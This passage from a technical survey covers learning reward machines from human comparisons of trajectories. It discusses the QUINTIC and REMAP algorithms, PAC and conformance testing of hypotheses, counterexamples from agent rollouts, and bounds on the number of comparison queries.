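The two-state machine is still wrong, because it rewards every new delivery, while the true machine rewards only the first. Suppose the teacher also ranks c and o equal to the empty word ε, co above ε, and coo and coco equal to co. Then c and o must both have reward 0 in the initial state. Since co has a positive total reward, c must lead to the second state, and o must have a positive reward there. If the machine is in the second state after co, the last o in coo is rewarded again, and if it is in the initial state, the last o in coco is. Both cases contradict the ties, so the learner needs a third state. The argument also holds with discounting, which makes the second reward smaller but not zero.

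### Why a tie no longer justifies a merge

QUINTIC, the algorithm that Hsiung and colleagues published in 2024, chooses which trajectories to compare. Like REMAP, it learns a Moore machine, so each reward belongs to the state that the machine enters. It builds on REMAP's symbolic table but can't use REMAP's rule that words of equal rank share a variable. The following machine, adapted from an example by Hsiung and colleagues, shows why.

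| State | Reward on entry | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | A | B |
| A | 1 | A | B |
| B | 3 | C | C |
| C | 5 | C | C |

Without discounting, aaa and b both have a return of 3, so the teacher judges them equal. REMAP would then permanently give both words the same variable, even though the last reward is 1 for aaa and 3 for b, and the two words end in different states.

A strict preference can also mislead the learner. The words a and aa end in the same state, but their returns are 1 and 2. So under the return rule, neither a tie nor a strict preference shows whether two words reach different states, whereas a strict preference under the final-output rule proved that they did.

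### Recovering single rewards from totals

QUINTIC's table holds a variable v(w) for the last reward of each word w. The return of a word is the sum of the variables for all its prefixes. In the example, the preference for b over aa becomes v(b) > v(a) + v(aa). The tie between ba and bb becomes v(b) + v(ba) = v(b) + v(bb), so v(ba) = v(bb). Since every prefix needs a variable, the table must contain more words than REMAP's. When the learner adds a suffix such as co, it must also add c.

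To decide whether two words belong to the same state, the learner needs to compare single rewards. Let x be the word s followed by one more symbol, and y the word t followed by one more symbol. Their last rewards differ by

v(x) − v(y) = [G(x) − G(y)] − [G(s) − G(t)].

The learner knows only the sign of each bracket. If y was ahead before the last step and x is ahead after it, x must have earned more on that step. If they were tied both before and after, they earned the same. But if x was ahead both before and after, the last step may have widened or narrowed the gap.

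The learner can also compare each word with the same word minus its last letter, which shows whether the last reward was positive, zero or negative. This is enough to compare the last rewards of two words unless both are positive or both are negative.

| Last rewards compared | Before the last step | After the last step | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and a | tie | b ahead | b earned more |
| ba and bb | tie | tie | equal |
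| ba and a | b ahead of ε | ba ahead of a | undecided (true rewards 5 and 1) |
| aa and a | a ahead of ε | aa ahead of a | undecided (both 1) |

All the rewards in the table are positive, so the second test settles neither undecided case. The last row is a particular problem because a and aa lead to the same state, and the learner can't recognise the loop on a until it can treat their rewards as equal.

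### Guessing equalities and searching for a machine

QUINTIC handles undecided pairs by hypothesizing which rewards are equal and then checking whether this yields a correct machine. Hsiung and colleagues use a MaxSMT solver, which satisfies all required constraints and as many optional ones as possible.

1. The learner creates variables for new words, asks the teacher to rank the words, and records what the answers imply about their returns.
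2. It applies the two tests above and lists the pairs of rewards that remain undecided.
3. The solver finds reward values that satisfy every recorded constraint and make as many of the undecided pairs equal as possible. The learner provisionally merges variables that have the same value.
4. The learner repairs the table, as in L*, until it is closed and consistent. New words send it back to step 1, and later conjectures must agree with the earlier ones.
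5. It reads off the states and transitions and checks them against earlier counterexamples. It then submits the possible assignments of rewards, one after another, in equivalence queries.
6. If the teacher rejects them all, the learner withdraws its latest conjecture, adds the counterexamples and their prefixes to the table, and tries another.

Making many rewards equal tends to make more rows equal, which gives a smaller machine. This is only a heuristic for choosing what to try first.

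The learner has to store counterexamples as facts about returns, because what they imply about individual rewards depends on the machine's transitions. Suppose the learner proposes a machine that gives ba a return of 6 when the true return is 8. The teacher reports the 8 if feedback is strong, but with weak feedback the learner knows only that the return is not 6. If a later machine reads ba by moving to the state for b and then to the state for a, the strong feedback gives the equation v(b) + v(a) = 8. Under other transitions, the same feedback would give a different equation.

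A wrong conjecture can start an endless series of repairs, each of which adds words and requires another conjecture. QUINTIC therefore uses iterative deepening. It limits the number of successive conjectures, tries every sequence of conjectures within that limit, and raises the limit by one if none leads to the correct machine.

When a conjecture fails on a table with m variables, QUINTIC rules it out only for tables with at most m variables, because the conjectured equalities may be true even though the table lacks the words needed to build the right machine. Once QUINTIC has ruled out every conjecture for the current table, it must add more words.

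### What Hsiung and colleagues prove

Hsiung and colleagues prove that this search covers the whole space of automata and that the machine it returns is minimal. The proof of coverage relies on iterative deepening, which eventually reaches any chain of finite length. To prove minimality, they argue that every table describing the correct machine yields the same states once equal rows are combined, so it doesn't matter which of these tables the search reaches first.

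Both results assume exact equivalence queries and a teacher who never makes mistakes. The learner must also know how the teacher combines rewards, for example as a plain or discounted sum. Unlike the REMAP paper, the QUINTIC paper gives no bound on the number of queries.

Hsiung and colleagues define the automata with a finite list of possible outputs, but their summary of the valuations allows any rational number for sums. As with REMAP, weak feedback requires a finite list. Strong feedback does not require one for sums, because each counterexample gives a linear equation that the previous rewards violated. For fixed transitions, the learner therefore needs at most as many of these equations as there are unknown rewards.

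"Minimal" here means smallest among machines that are correct on every word, including words the environment cannot produce. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can represent the same reward function and differ only on such words. A machine smaller than QUINTIC's may therefore be enough to train an agent in a particular environment.

### Sums, discounted sums, products and classes

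QUINTIC can learn from a teacher who values words in any of four ways. In each, a word's value depends only on the value of its prefix and one new output, v(sσ).

| Valuation | Value of sσ | Value of ε | How the learner compares two last outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Val(s) + v(sσ) | 0 | Both tests above |
| Discounted sum | Val(s) + γ^\|sσ\| v(sσ) | 0 | Both tests for words of equal length, otherwise only the test of sign |
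| Product | Val(s) × v(sσ) | 1 | Both tests, with 1 in place of 0 |
| Class | v(sσ) | class of the initial state | Directly, from one comparison |

Discounting leaves more pairs undecided. If two words differ in length, their last rewards are multiplied by different powers of γ, so a change in the gap between the returns doesn't show which reward was larger. Unlike the definition of G above, this formula discounts the first reward once. This multiplies every return by the same factor, γ, so the ranking doesn't change.

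In the product case, all outputs are positive, and comparing a word with its prefix shows whether the last factor was above or below 1. Taking logarithms would turn the products into sums, but Z3, the solver that Hsiung and colleagues used, does not support logarithms. It therefore has to solve polynomial inequalities, which take longer than linear ones.

The class valuation is the final-output rule, so it leaves no undecided pairs.

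### Tests on 25 automata

Hsiung and colleagues tested QUINTIC on 25 automata with various alphabets and numbers of states, and it learned all of them. A program answered the comparisons according to each valuation and checked equivalence by inspecting the true automaton's transitions and outputs. They combined strong or weak feedback with two versions of the solver's objective and ran each variant 100 times on each automaton.

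Hsiung and colleagues report the costs in bar charts. For each of four automata, the table gives the approximate top of the chart's scale, which covers all valuations and variants, so the figures are rough upper bounds.

| Automaton | Comparisons | Variables | Undecided pairs | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testB | 40 | 30 | 300 | 40 seconds |
| simple_office_t4_C | 600 | 400 | 40 | 2 seconds |
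| simple_craft_t105_A | 400 | 200 | 300 | 2 seconds |
| simple_rm_B7 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 25 minutes |

A larger table did not always take longer to solve. The office automaton needed many more comparisons than testB but far less solver time. The number of undecided pairs doesn't fully explain the difference, since testB and the craft automaton have a similar maximum number of these pairs but very different maximum times. The valuation may explain part of it, because Hsiung and colleagues found discounted sums and products harder than the other two valuations.

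The baseline was REMAP, whose teacher compared classes. On average, QUINTIC made at least as many comparisons as REMAP on every automaton. It usually collected many more inequalities, because wrong conjectures made it add words to the table. It also needed more solver time on all automata except trivial ones, even when both algorithms learned from classes. The number of equivalence queries remained small, and the charts' scales go no higher than six.

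Strong feedback tended to reduce solver time but did not consistently reduce the number of conjectures. This is surprising, since an exact return seems much more informative than being told that one value is wrong. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that an exact return may still leave as many possible solutions, because many combinations of rewards can add up to the same total.

The choice of objective mattered more than the strength of the feedback. The second version first looks for equalities that would make the current table closed and consistent with few states, then maximises the number of equal pairs. It slightly reduced the number of variables, conjectures and inequalities, but solving for two objectives took longer than solving for one.

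Hsiung and colleagues also tested QUINTIC with parts of the algorithm removed. Without iterative deepening, it failed to terminate on some automata under the product valuation because it kept enlarging the table along a wrong chain. It still learned all 25 automata under the other three valuations. Iterative deepening is therefore necessary for the general guarantee, but QUINTIC did not need it for sums in these tests.

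Adding counterexamples to the table mattered more in practice. Without them, the learner could enlarge the table only by adding the shortest missing word, which might be unrelated to the error. It then ran out of memory on some automata, including simple_craft_t105_A. On simple_office_t4_C, the scale for the number of solver runs goes up to about 150 without counterexamples, compared with about 20 with them.

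### Related methods up to October 2026

QUINTIC appears to be the only published algorithm that synthesises a reward machine from comparisons of returns. Recent work addresses parts of the same problem but uses other data or produces another kind of reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) also uses constraint solving to find minimal machines. Its learner receives a noisy reward at each step. In their 2026 work on raw state trajectories, Shehab and colleagues choose which trajectories to extend to reduce the data they need, but they learn from a policy instead of comparisons.

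*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) learns from comparisons of returns, but it fits a decision tree that computes a reward from features of the current step. The tree has no automaton state, so the reward can depend on earlier events only if the features include them. *RLAF* (2025) reverses the problem by starting with a known automaton, using it to generate preferences between trajectories, and training a reward function on those preferences instead of human feedback.

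## Testing a hypothesis without inspecting the true automaton

REMAP and QUINTIC stop when the teacher accepts a hypothesis. In the published experiments with both, the teacher was a program with access to the true automaton. For REMAP's exact tests, Hsiung and colleagues used a variant of the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which runs two automata side by side and checks that their outputs agree in every pair of states they can reach together. A three-state and a four-state machine have at most 12 such pairs, so the check is quick even though there are infinitely many words.

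A person can judge trajectories they are shown, and they might spot an obvious mistake in a diagram of the hypothesis, such as a reward for visiting the office without coffee. But they cannot certify that the hypothesis is right on every word, because they have no second automaton to run against it. The learner therefore has to search for counterexamples by trying words, and the errors it finds depend on how it chooses those words.

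### Random words and the PAC guarantee

In the sampled version of REMAP, the teacher draws words at random from a fixed distribution and returns the first one for which the hypothesis gives the wrong output. If it finds none, it accepts. Hsiung and colleagues prove that the k-th test needs at least

(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

words. Here ε is the share of words on which the final machine may be wrong, and d is the acceptable probability of ending up with a worse machine.

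A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of words passes a test on m independently drawn words with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Requiring e^(−εm) ≤ d/2^k for the kth test gives the number of words above. The probabilities of accepting a bad hypothesis, summed over any number of tests, are then at most d/2 + d/4 + d/8 + … = d.

With ε = d = 0.05, the first equivalence query needs 74 words, the second 88 and the tenth 199. The coffee task has four Moore states and two outputs, so REMAP makes at most five equivalence queries, which need at most 510 words in total.

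This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With these settings, there is at least a 95% chance that the final machine gives the right output for at least 95% of words drawn from the same distribution. The machine may still differ from the true automaton, and the guarantee applies only to words drawn from that distribution.

It also doesn't promise that each hypothesis is better than the last. Hsiung and colleagues' proof claims that the error never increases, but this is false in the coffee task. Suppose the distribution gives co a probability of 10% and cocco 90%. REMAP's first hypothesis, which always outputs 0, is wrong only on co. After REMAP receives co as a counterexample, its three-state hypothesis is right on co but wrongly rewards the second delivery in cocco, so the error rises from 10% to 90%. The guarantee still holds, because the calculation above doesn't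 need the error to fall steadily. But someone who stops before a hypothesis passes a test can't assume that the latest machine is the best so far.

In this procedure the teacher looks up the true output of every sampled word. A person in that role would have to score 74 trajectories for the first test alone, and comparisons were meant to avoid that kind of work. The learner could instead draw random pairs and check whether the person ranks each pair as the hypothesis does. The same formula applies, but ε is now the share of pairs that the hypothesis ranks wrongly.

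### Recovery and regret on 14 tasks

Hsiung and colleagues tested sampled REMAP on four OfficeWorld tasks and ten tasks from CraftWorld, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent collects materials and makes tools in a certain order. They ran it 100 times on each task. The teacher generated each word by drawing a length from a geometric distribution with a mean of 5 and then choosing each symbol uniformly at random.

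As the number of words per test grew, the share of runs that recovered the true machine approached 100% on all 14 tasks. Each run used a fixed number of words per test, although the theorem requires that number to grow with k. Diagrams of individual runs cover tests of 25 to 500 words. For ε = d = 0.05, 25 words are too few even for the first test, while 500 are enough for the first 31 tests.

A run counted as a success if the learned machine agreed with the true one on every word in a large test set. This set contained about 36,000 words for the four OfficeWorld tasks and the first four CraftWorld tasks, and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for the other six. It included both random words and words built by following paths through the true machine. The path-based words make the result more convincing because they reach states that random words seldom reach. However, someone learning from a person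 could not build this kind of test set, because it requires the true machine.

Hsiung and colleagues also measured regret, the reward an agent loses by training on the learned machine instead of the true one. They trained agents for 200,000 steps in OfficeWorld and 2 million in CraftWorld, and averaged the reward per step over the last half of training. For each task, they compared 1,000 training runs on learned machines, ten per machine, with 100 on the true machine. Average regret fell to zero on all tasks as the tests grew. This is good evidence that sampling works on tasks of this size when a program can supply thousands of correct outputs.

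### What random words miss

Random sampling rarely produces the specific sequences that a task rewards. A random word has length 5 with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, and with eight symbols there are 8⁵ = 32,768 words of that length. The probability of drawing one particular five-symbol word is about 2.5 in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the teacher would need to draw about 1.2 million words.

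Errors usually affect more than one word, because irrelevant symbols can come between the important ones. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes five events in a fixed order, and any other symbol leaves the state unchanged. About one random word in 1,000 ends exactly when the task is completed. A machine that always outputs 0 is therefore wrong on only 0.1% of words. It passes a test of 74 words 93% of the time and satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.05, although an agent trained on it would learn nothing about the task.

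Many random words are also impossible in the environment. REMAP has a symbol for every combination of events, so three events give eight symbols, four of which contain two or three events at once. If the events happen in different places, those four symbols never occur, and only one random word in six avoids them all. A machine could be wrong on 30% of the words that avoid them and still be right on 95% of all random words.

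Drawing words from trajectories that an agent can produce would remove the second problem but not the first, since an agent that acts at random also seldom completes a long task.

### Rollouts of a trained agent

Learners that observe rewards often test a hypothesis by training a policy on it, running the policy to produce trajectories (called rollouts), and looking for rewards that the hypothesis did not predict. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that counterexamples then come from the agent's experience, without a teacher who knows the whole reward function.

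The procedure of Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, runs L* with the agent in the role of the teacher:

1. When L* proposes an automaton, the learner searches its stored trajectories for one that the automaton classifies wrongly.
2. If there is none, the agent continues reinforcement learning, treating the automaton's state as part of its own state.
3. As soon as a new trajectory contradicts the automaton, the learner returns it to L* as a counterexample.

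Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm does and the agent takes every action in every state with at least some fixed positive probability. Without this exploration, the agent might never produce a trajectory that exposes an error.

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar test in its algorithm, AFRAI-RL. The algorithm's guarantee covers only label sequences that the environment can produce, which is enough for finding a good policy in that environment. The guarantee also requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) × (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For a three-state machine on a grid of 108 squares, that is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps.

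In the experiments, episodes of 200 to 800 steps were enough for AFRAI-RL to converge to an optimal policy on three OfficeWorld tasks, after about 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0 million training steps. Of the three methods it was compared with, only a SAT-based learner converged on any of these tasks, taking about 4.5 million steps on the third. So episodes much shorter than the required length can work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

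Xu and colleagues introduced the SAT-based learner in a 2019 paper and proved that it changes its hypothesis only finitely many times. The learner keeps every counterexample, so it never proposes the same machine twice. It always chooses the smallest machine that fits, so it never proposes one larger than the true machine, and there are only finitely many machines up to that size. The same argument works for stored comparisons under the final-output rule if the list of outputs is finite. It shows that the hypotheses eventually stop changing, but the last one is correct only if the agent would have found any remaining counterexample.

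### When the person only compares rollouts

An observed reward shows the step at which the hypothesis went wrong. When the person only compares trajectories, a single rollout provides no evidence, and a counterexample is a pair that the person and the hypothesis rank differently. The pair doesn't show which trajectory the hypothesis scores incorrectly.

Searching old trajectories also becomes less useful, because a learner such as REMAP already fits every comparison it has recorded. The search can only find new pairs to ask about.

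Whether a comparison reveals an error in the hypothesis depends on the pair chosen. In the coffee task, suppose the hypothesis is a two-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for every office visit after the first coffee, while the person ranks by undiscounted return. An agent trained on the hypothesis might produce coooo. Comparing this with ooooo, a rollout from an earlier policy that never fetched coffee, doesn't reveal the error, because coooo ranks higher under the hypothesis and the person prefers it too. Comparing two copies of coooo doesn't help either, since they tie under any machine. But if the learner compares coooo with co, the hypothesis predicts returns of 4 and 1, whereas the person says they are equal.

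A learner could therefore compare each rollout with shorter versions of itself. Here the hypothesis predicts that each of co, coo and cooo is better than the one before. The person first disagrees by judging co and coo equal, so the false reward is at the second office visit. These comparisons recover some of the detail that step-by-step rewards would provide, without extra episodes. The method works less well if the shorter version stops in the middle of the task, because people may then judge it by what they expect to happen next.

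An unexpected answer may also be a mistake by the person. Corazza and colleagues face a similar problem with noisy rewards. Their learner changes the machine's structure only when two rewards observed for the same transition differ by more than twice the permitted noise. Otherwise, it adjusts the reward estimates. A comparison doesn't measure how strongly the person prefers one trajectory, so a learner can't apply this test to a single surprising answer.

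Hsiung and colleagues did not test REMAP with rollouts, so how well any of this works with comparisons is an open question.

### Errors that a policy exposes and errors it avoids

Training a policy searches for trajectories that have high reward under the hypothesis. It therefore tends to find rewards that the hypothesis gives by mistake, and can find them much sooner than random sampling. In the earlier task with five ordered events, suppose the hypothesis is right except that it gives another reward of 1 whenever the fifth event recurs after completion. Only about one random word in 1,900 ends with this false reward, but a well-trained agent would collect it in every episode that is long enough.

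Rewards missing from the hypothesis have the opposite effect, because the agent has no reason to seek them. Suppose the person assigns a reward of 5 to delivering mail and 1 to delivering coffee, but the hypothesis includes only the coffee reward. The agent delivers coffee every time, and the person's rankings of its rollouts agree with the hypothesis.

Random exploration will eventually reveal the mail, but it can take a very long time. If an agent with four actions chooses at random on 10% of its steps, it takes any particular action other than the one its policy selects with a probability of 2.5%. A detour of ten such steps has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶. Random words would reveal this error far sooner, because picking up mail and delivering it takes only two symbols.

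*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) handles missing rewards by having a domain expert specify the value a good policy should achieve. The learner computes the best policy for each hypothesis. If that policy's expected value is below the expert's figure, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the learner searches for a counterexample by acting uniformly at random. Otherwise, it follows the policy and checks for rewards that differ from the hypothesis's predictions.

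Someone who only compares trajectories cannot easily supply such a figure, because comparisons don't fix the scale of the rewards. They could instead describe or demonstrate a trajectory they think is better than the agent's. If the hypothesis ranks it no higher, the pair is a counterexample. In the mail example, demonstrating one mail delivery would be enough. This takes more effort than comparing, but it is needed only when the agent's behaviour looks worse than it should.

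Errors on words that the environment can't produce never show up in rollouts, and they matter only if someone reuses the machine in another environment.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing replaces random testing with a list of test words that is certain to expose any error, provided the true machine has no more than a given number of states. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) combine it with L* to learn reward machines from observed rewards. They note that a finite list can guarantee this only if the number of states is limited.

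The W-method is a standard way to build such a list by joining three parts. Suppose the hypothesis has n states and the true machine has at most m.

- The first part leads to a state of the hypothesis and may then take one transition from it, so that together these parts cover every transition.
- The second is any sequence of up to m − n symbols, including the empty one. It gives the true machine a chance to enter states that the hypothesis lacks.
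- The third is a suffix from a set that distinguishes every two states of the hypothesis, like the columns of an observation table.

REMAP's three-state hypothesis for the coffee task is a small example. The first parts are ε, c, o, cc, co, coc and coo, and the suffixes are ε and o. If the true machine may have four states, the middle part is ε, c or o. These combine into 23 distinct words, 11 of which are already in the table. Of the 12 new words, cocco and cooco expose an error that no shorter word reveals, since the hypothesis wrongly rewards the second delivery in each.

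Because the task has only two outputs, a person who follows the final-output rule could reveal each new word's output by comparing it once with a word of known output. Under the return rule, one comparison does not reveal a word's last reward, so the list's guarantee no longer holds.

The number of test words rises steeply with the number of states the hypothesis might be missing. The next table is for a hypothesis with four states, an alphabet of eight symbols and three distinguishing suffixes. Its counts are of all combinations, before removing repeated words.

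| Extra states allowed | Test words, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 891 |
| 2 | 7,227 |
| 3 | 57,915 |

Each extra state multiplies the number by roughly the size of the alphabet. A person could perhaps work through the first row, but that row only rules out other machines with at most four states, so the learner could still miss a fifth stage of the task. A high limit on the number of states makes the test too long, but with a low limit the learner may accept a wrong machine. The person would also need to see a trajectory for every word, and some words may be impossible to produce even if the agent can return to its starting position after each attempt, as Rens and Raskin assume.

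Shehab and colleagues use a similar limit to bound trajectory length in their method for learning from an expert's policy. If the true and learned machines run together along a trajectory longer than the bound, some combination of environment state, true machine state and learned machine state must repeat. Removing the loop between the repeats doesn't change where either machine ends up, so any disagreement also appears on a trajectory within the bound. Their method detects errors through the expert's choices of action, so it would need a different rule to use a person's comparisons.

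## How many comparisons are needed, and which to ask

A person will tire after far fewer comparisons than the thousands a program can answer. The number a learner needs depends partly on the target machine and partly on how well the learner chooses which pairs to compare.

### Counting the possible machines

The number of possible answers to a query limits how much the learner can find out from it. A membership query has two answers, so it yields at most 1 bit of information. A comparison with three answers yields at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a value query with V possible outputs yields at most log₂ V bits.

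These limits give a rough minimum for the number of queries. Take Moore machines with four states, eight symbols and the outputs 0 and 1. Each of the 32 transitions can lead to any of four states, and each state has one of two outputs, so there are 4³² × 2⁴ = 2⁶⁸ possible tables. Many of these describe the same machine, because the three non-initial states can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways. One table in eight also gives every state the same output, which makes it equivalent to a one-state machine. About 2⁶⁵ machines remain, so identifying one takes roughly 65 bits. Since k comparisons can distinguish at most 3ᵏ machines, the learner needs about 42 comparisons, or 66 membership queries.

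This estimate ignores counterexamples, which can contain much more information than a single comparison. It also counts every possible machine. In most real tasks, most symbols leave the state unchanged, and a learner restricted to such machines would have far fewer candidates.

In practice, answers usually yield less than the maximum. If half of all words have output 1, two random words tie half the time, and the answer yields 1.5 bits. If only one word in 1,000 has output 1, as in the earlier task with five ordered events, the teacher almost always answers "equal" and a random comparison yields about 0.02 bits. Under the membership-respecting rule, a strict preference excludes one of the four ways to label two words. If all four were equally likely beforehand, it gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, less than half as much as a label.

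### A secret word

Some machines take far more comparisons to learn than the count suggests. An example is the earlier automaton that accepts a single binary word of length n. For n = 20, 13 comparisons would suffice to find the word if each answer yielded the full 1.58 bits. But any two rejected words tie, so the learner may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, or 524,288, and each extra symbol doubles the number.

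Labels alone have the same weakness, a result that *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) attributes to Angluin.

A single counterexample solves the problem. If the learner proposes an automaton that rejects every word, the only counterexample is the secret word, so the teacher's answer reveals all 20 bits at once. Polynomial bounds such as REMAP's depend on the teacher supplying counterexamples, but they don't count the work of finding them. If the teacher searches by trying random words, finding the counterexample is just as hard as the original search.

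### What the general theory says about comparisons

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, study a learner that must label every example in a pool. A hidden function gives each example a score. The label indicates whether the score is positive or negative, and a comparison indicates which of two examples scores higher. In their illustration, a label records whether someone liked a film, and a comparison records which of two films that person preferred.

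The central measure is the inference dimension, the smallest number k such that any set of k examples contains at least one whose label follows from the answers to queries about the others. If k is finite, the learner can label a pool of N examples with on the order of k log k log N queries. Some pools of about k examples require on the order of k queries.

In the classic favourable case, a straight line separates positive points from negative ones in the plane. With labels alone, the learner may have to ask about nearly every point. Comparisons show which points lie closest to the line, which lets the learner infer the labels of many points further away, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. In three dimensions, this advantage disappears in the worst case. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) recovers it in higher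 dimensions if the points come from a well-behaved distribution.

The lower bound also applies to automata. Suppose the pool contains all binary words of length n and the true automaton rejects every one. Even if the learner knows the answers for all but one of these words, the last could still be the secret word. The inference dimension is therefore greater than 2ⁿ. Kane and colleagues use the same idea to prove their lower bound for linear classifiers, with a family in which each classifier accepts at most one point.

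The favourable result is harder to transfer to automata. Comparisons help in the plane because the scores depend on the same line as the labels but contain more detail. Under the final-output rule with two outputs, the score is the label, so the labels of two words determine how the teacher compares them. Comparisons can therefore save at most a constant factor.

A teacher whose ranking reflects progress could help much more. Suppose the teacher prefers whichever word of length n matches more symbols of the secret word before the first mistake. The learner can compare two words that differ in their first symbol, keep the better symbol, and continue with the second. It finds a 20-symbol secret with 20 comparisons instead of half a million. People who watch a robot attempt a task may well rank failures this way, but the learner has to interpret their preferences as rankings of progress. REMAP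 would instead treat a preference between two failures as a difference in reward.

In theory, a learner could reach the counting limit by asking yes-or-no questions that always halve the set of candidates. Kane and colleagues warn against this, citing a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which a learner that asked people to label artificial examples performed poorly, possibly because some of the examples made no sense to them. Words that no trajectory produces could also make no sense to the people asked about them.

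### REMAP's bound and measured counts

REMAP needs at most n + V − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states and V is the number of possible outputs. This is close to what learners need when they can see labels. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* proves that L#, a recent label-based algorithm, needs n − 1 equivalence queries in the worst case.

Hsiung and colleagues bound the number of comparisons by counting the words in REMAP's table. If no counterexample is longer than m symbols, each adds at most m prefixes. Closing the table adds fewer than n more. Every prefix also needs a row for each one-symbol extension, and the table never has more than n suffixes. The number of words is therefore at most

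(n + m(n + V − 1)) × (1 + |Σ|) × n,

which is O(mn²) if the alphabet and the list of outputs are fixed. Sorting N words with quicksort takes on the order of N ln N comparisons, which gives O(mn² ln(mn²)). For L*, *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) gives O(mn²) membership queries, so replacing labels with comparisons adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

The bound can be far above the actual number of words. In the coffee task, with counterexamples co and cocco, the formula allows 348 words, but the final table contains only 27 distinct words.

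In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments with exact equivalence queries, the average number of comparisons closely followed 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different words in the final table (R² = 0.993). For 1,000 words this gives about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would need 1,000 value queries for the same table. The formula fails below about 110 words, where it gives fewer than the N − 1 comparisons required at minimum to connect N words in one ranking.

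When the teacher instead looked for counterexamples by sampling, REMAP usually used significantly more comparisons, but the number still grew in proportion to N ln N.

### Asking fewer comparisons

Sorting algorithms normally have to allow for every item being different, but REMAP's words have only V possible outputs, so the learner can use the binary search mentioned earlier, with one reference word for each output level. Once it has a reference word for every level, placing a new word takes at most ⌊log₂ V⌋ comparisons. If the word might belong to a new level, placing it can take one more. The total for N words is therefore about N log V, without the factor of ln N.

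With two outputs, the learner needs even fewer comparisons if it compares two new words with each other. A strict preference reveals both words' outputs. After a tie, the learner can treat the two words as one and compare them with another tied pair. If the outputs are equally common and unpredictable, this takes about two comparisons for every three words.

For a table of 1,000 words, the methods compare as follows.

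| Method | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 499,500 comparisons |
| REMAP, from the fitted formula | 1,460 comparisons |
| Reference words, two known levels | 1,000 comparisons |
| Pairs of new words, two equally common outputs | 667 comparisons |
| L* | 1,000 value queries |

These savings depend on ties. Under the return rule, 1,000 words may all have different returns, and sorting them then takes at least about 8,500 comparisons.

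Reference words would also help in the garden task. Given the four ranks, the learner can compare each word with a reference word of rank X. The answer "equal" means the word has rank X, "better" means it has the best rank, "worse" means the worst, and "incomparable" means Y. Rahmani and Fu's merging algorithm also needs explicit ties to group the words, so the learner would have to compare most words a second time, with a reference word of the same rank. For 200 words, this would take about 400 comparisons in total, whereas random samples of about 10,000 comparisons worked nine times out of ten.

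Shortening the table also saves queries. REMAP adds every prefix of a counterexample, although often only one position in the word exposes the error. The University of Oxford's *DFA learning* describes a version of L* that finds this position by binary search. With n states and counterexamples of up to m symbols, it needs at most about n²(1 + |Σ|) + n log₂ m membership queries. For ten states, eight symbols, two outputs and counterexamples of 20 symbols, this bound is about 940 queries, while the bound on REMAP's table is 20,700 words.

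The binary search also works with comparisons. The learner splits the counterexample in two, replaces the first part with the standard prefix for the state that the hypothesis reaches there, and asks whether the new word ties with the original. The words tie when the first part is empty, because they are identical, but not when it is the whole counterexample, because the hypothesis was wrong. The answer changes at some split in between, and the rest of the counterexample after that point is a suffix that separates two states. Hsiung and colleagues did not test this version.

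Several people could share the comparisons for one table, but some of the work must be done in sequence. Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues prove that even a polynomial number of parallel processors cannot identify a DFA with n states in less than about n/log n time. The learner generally needs one counterexample before it can propose the automaton that leads to the next counterexample.

### Choosing between a comparison and a label

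Shah and colleagues let the learner choose at each step between a comparison and a membership query, and the user sets a cost for each.

How useful comparisons are depends on the teacher. Suppose the teacher can rank any two of 1,000 words and puts every accepted word above every rejected one. The learner can then ask for the label of a random word, compare the others with it, and set aside those whose labels follow. If it repeats this on the remaining words, it needs about 14 labels on average and at most about 3,400 comparisons, instead of 1,000 labels. But if the teacher calls every pair incomparable, every comparison is wasted. The learner doesn't know in advance which kind of teacher it has.

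Shah and colleagues' method works in rounds:

1. The SAT solver finds two automata that fit all the answers so far.
2. The learner collects up to four words, including at least one that the two automata classify differently.
3. From these words, it picks the membership query and the comparison that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case.
4. It estimates a loss for each query, which is the query's cost, divided by the cost of the dearer type, times the share of candidates that would survive.
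5. Two rules, called "experts", recommend how likely the learner should be to choose each query. The pessimistic expert uses the worst-case loss but ignores the possibility of "incomparable". The historical expert uses the average loss from earlier queries of the same type.
6. The learner follows one of the experts, chosen at random with a bias towards the one that has done better so far. It asks the query, records the loss and updates the experts.

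This is a bandit algorithm, a standard way to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It guarantees a total loss not much higher than the learner would have had by following the better expert throughout. If most comparisons are answered "incomparable", the historical expert shifts towards labels.

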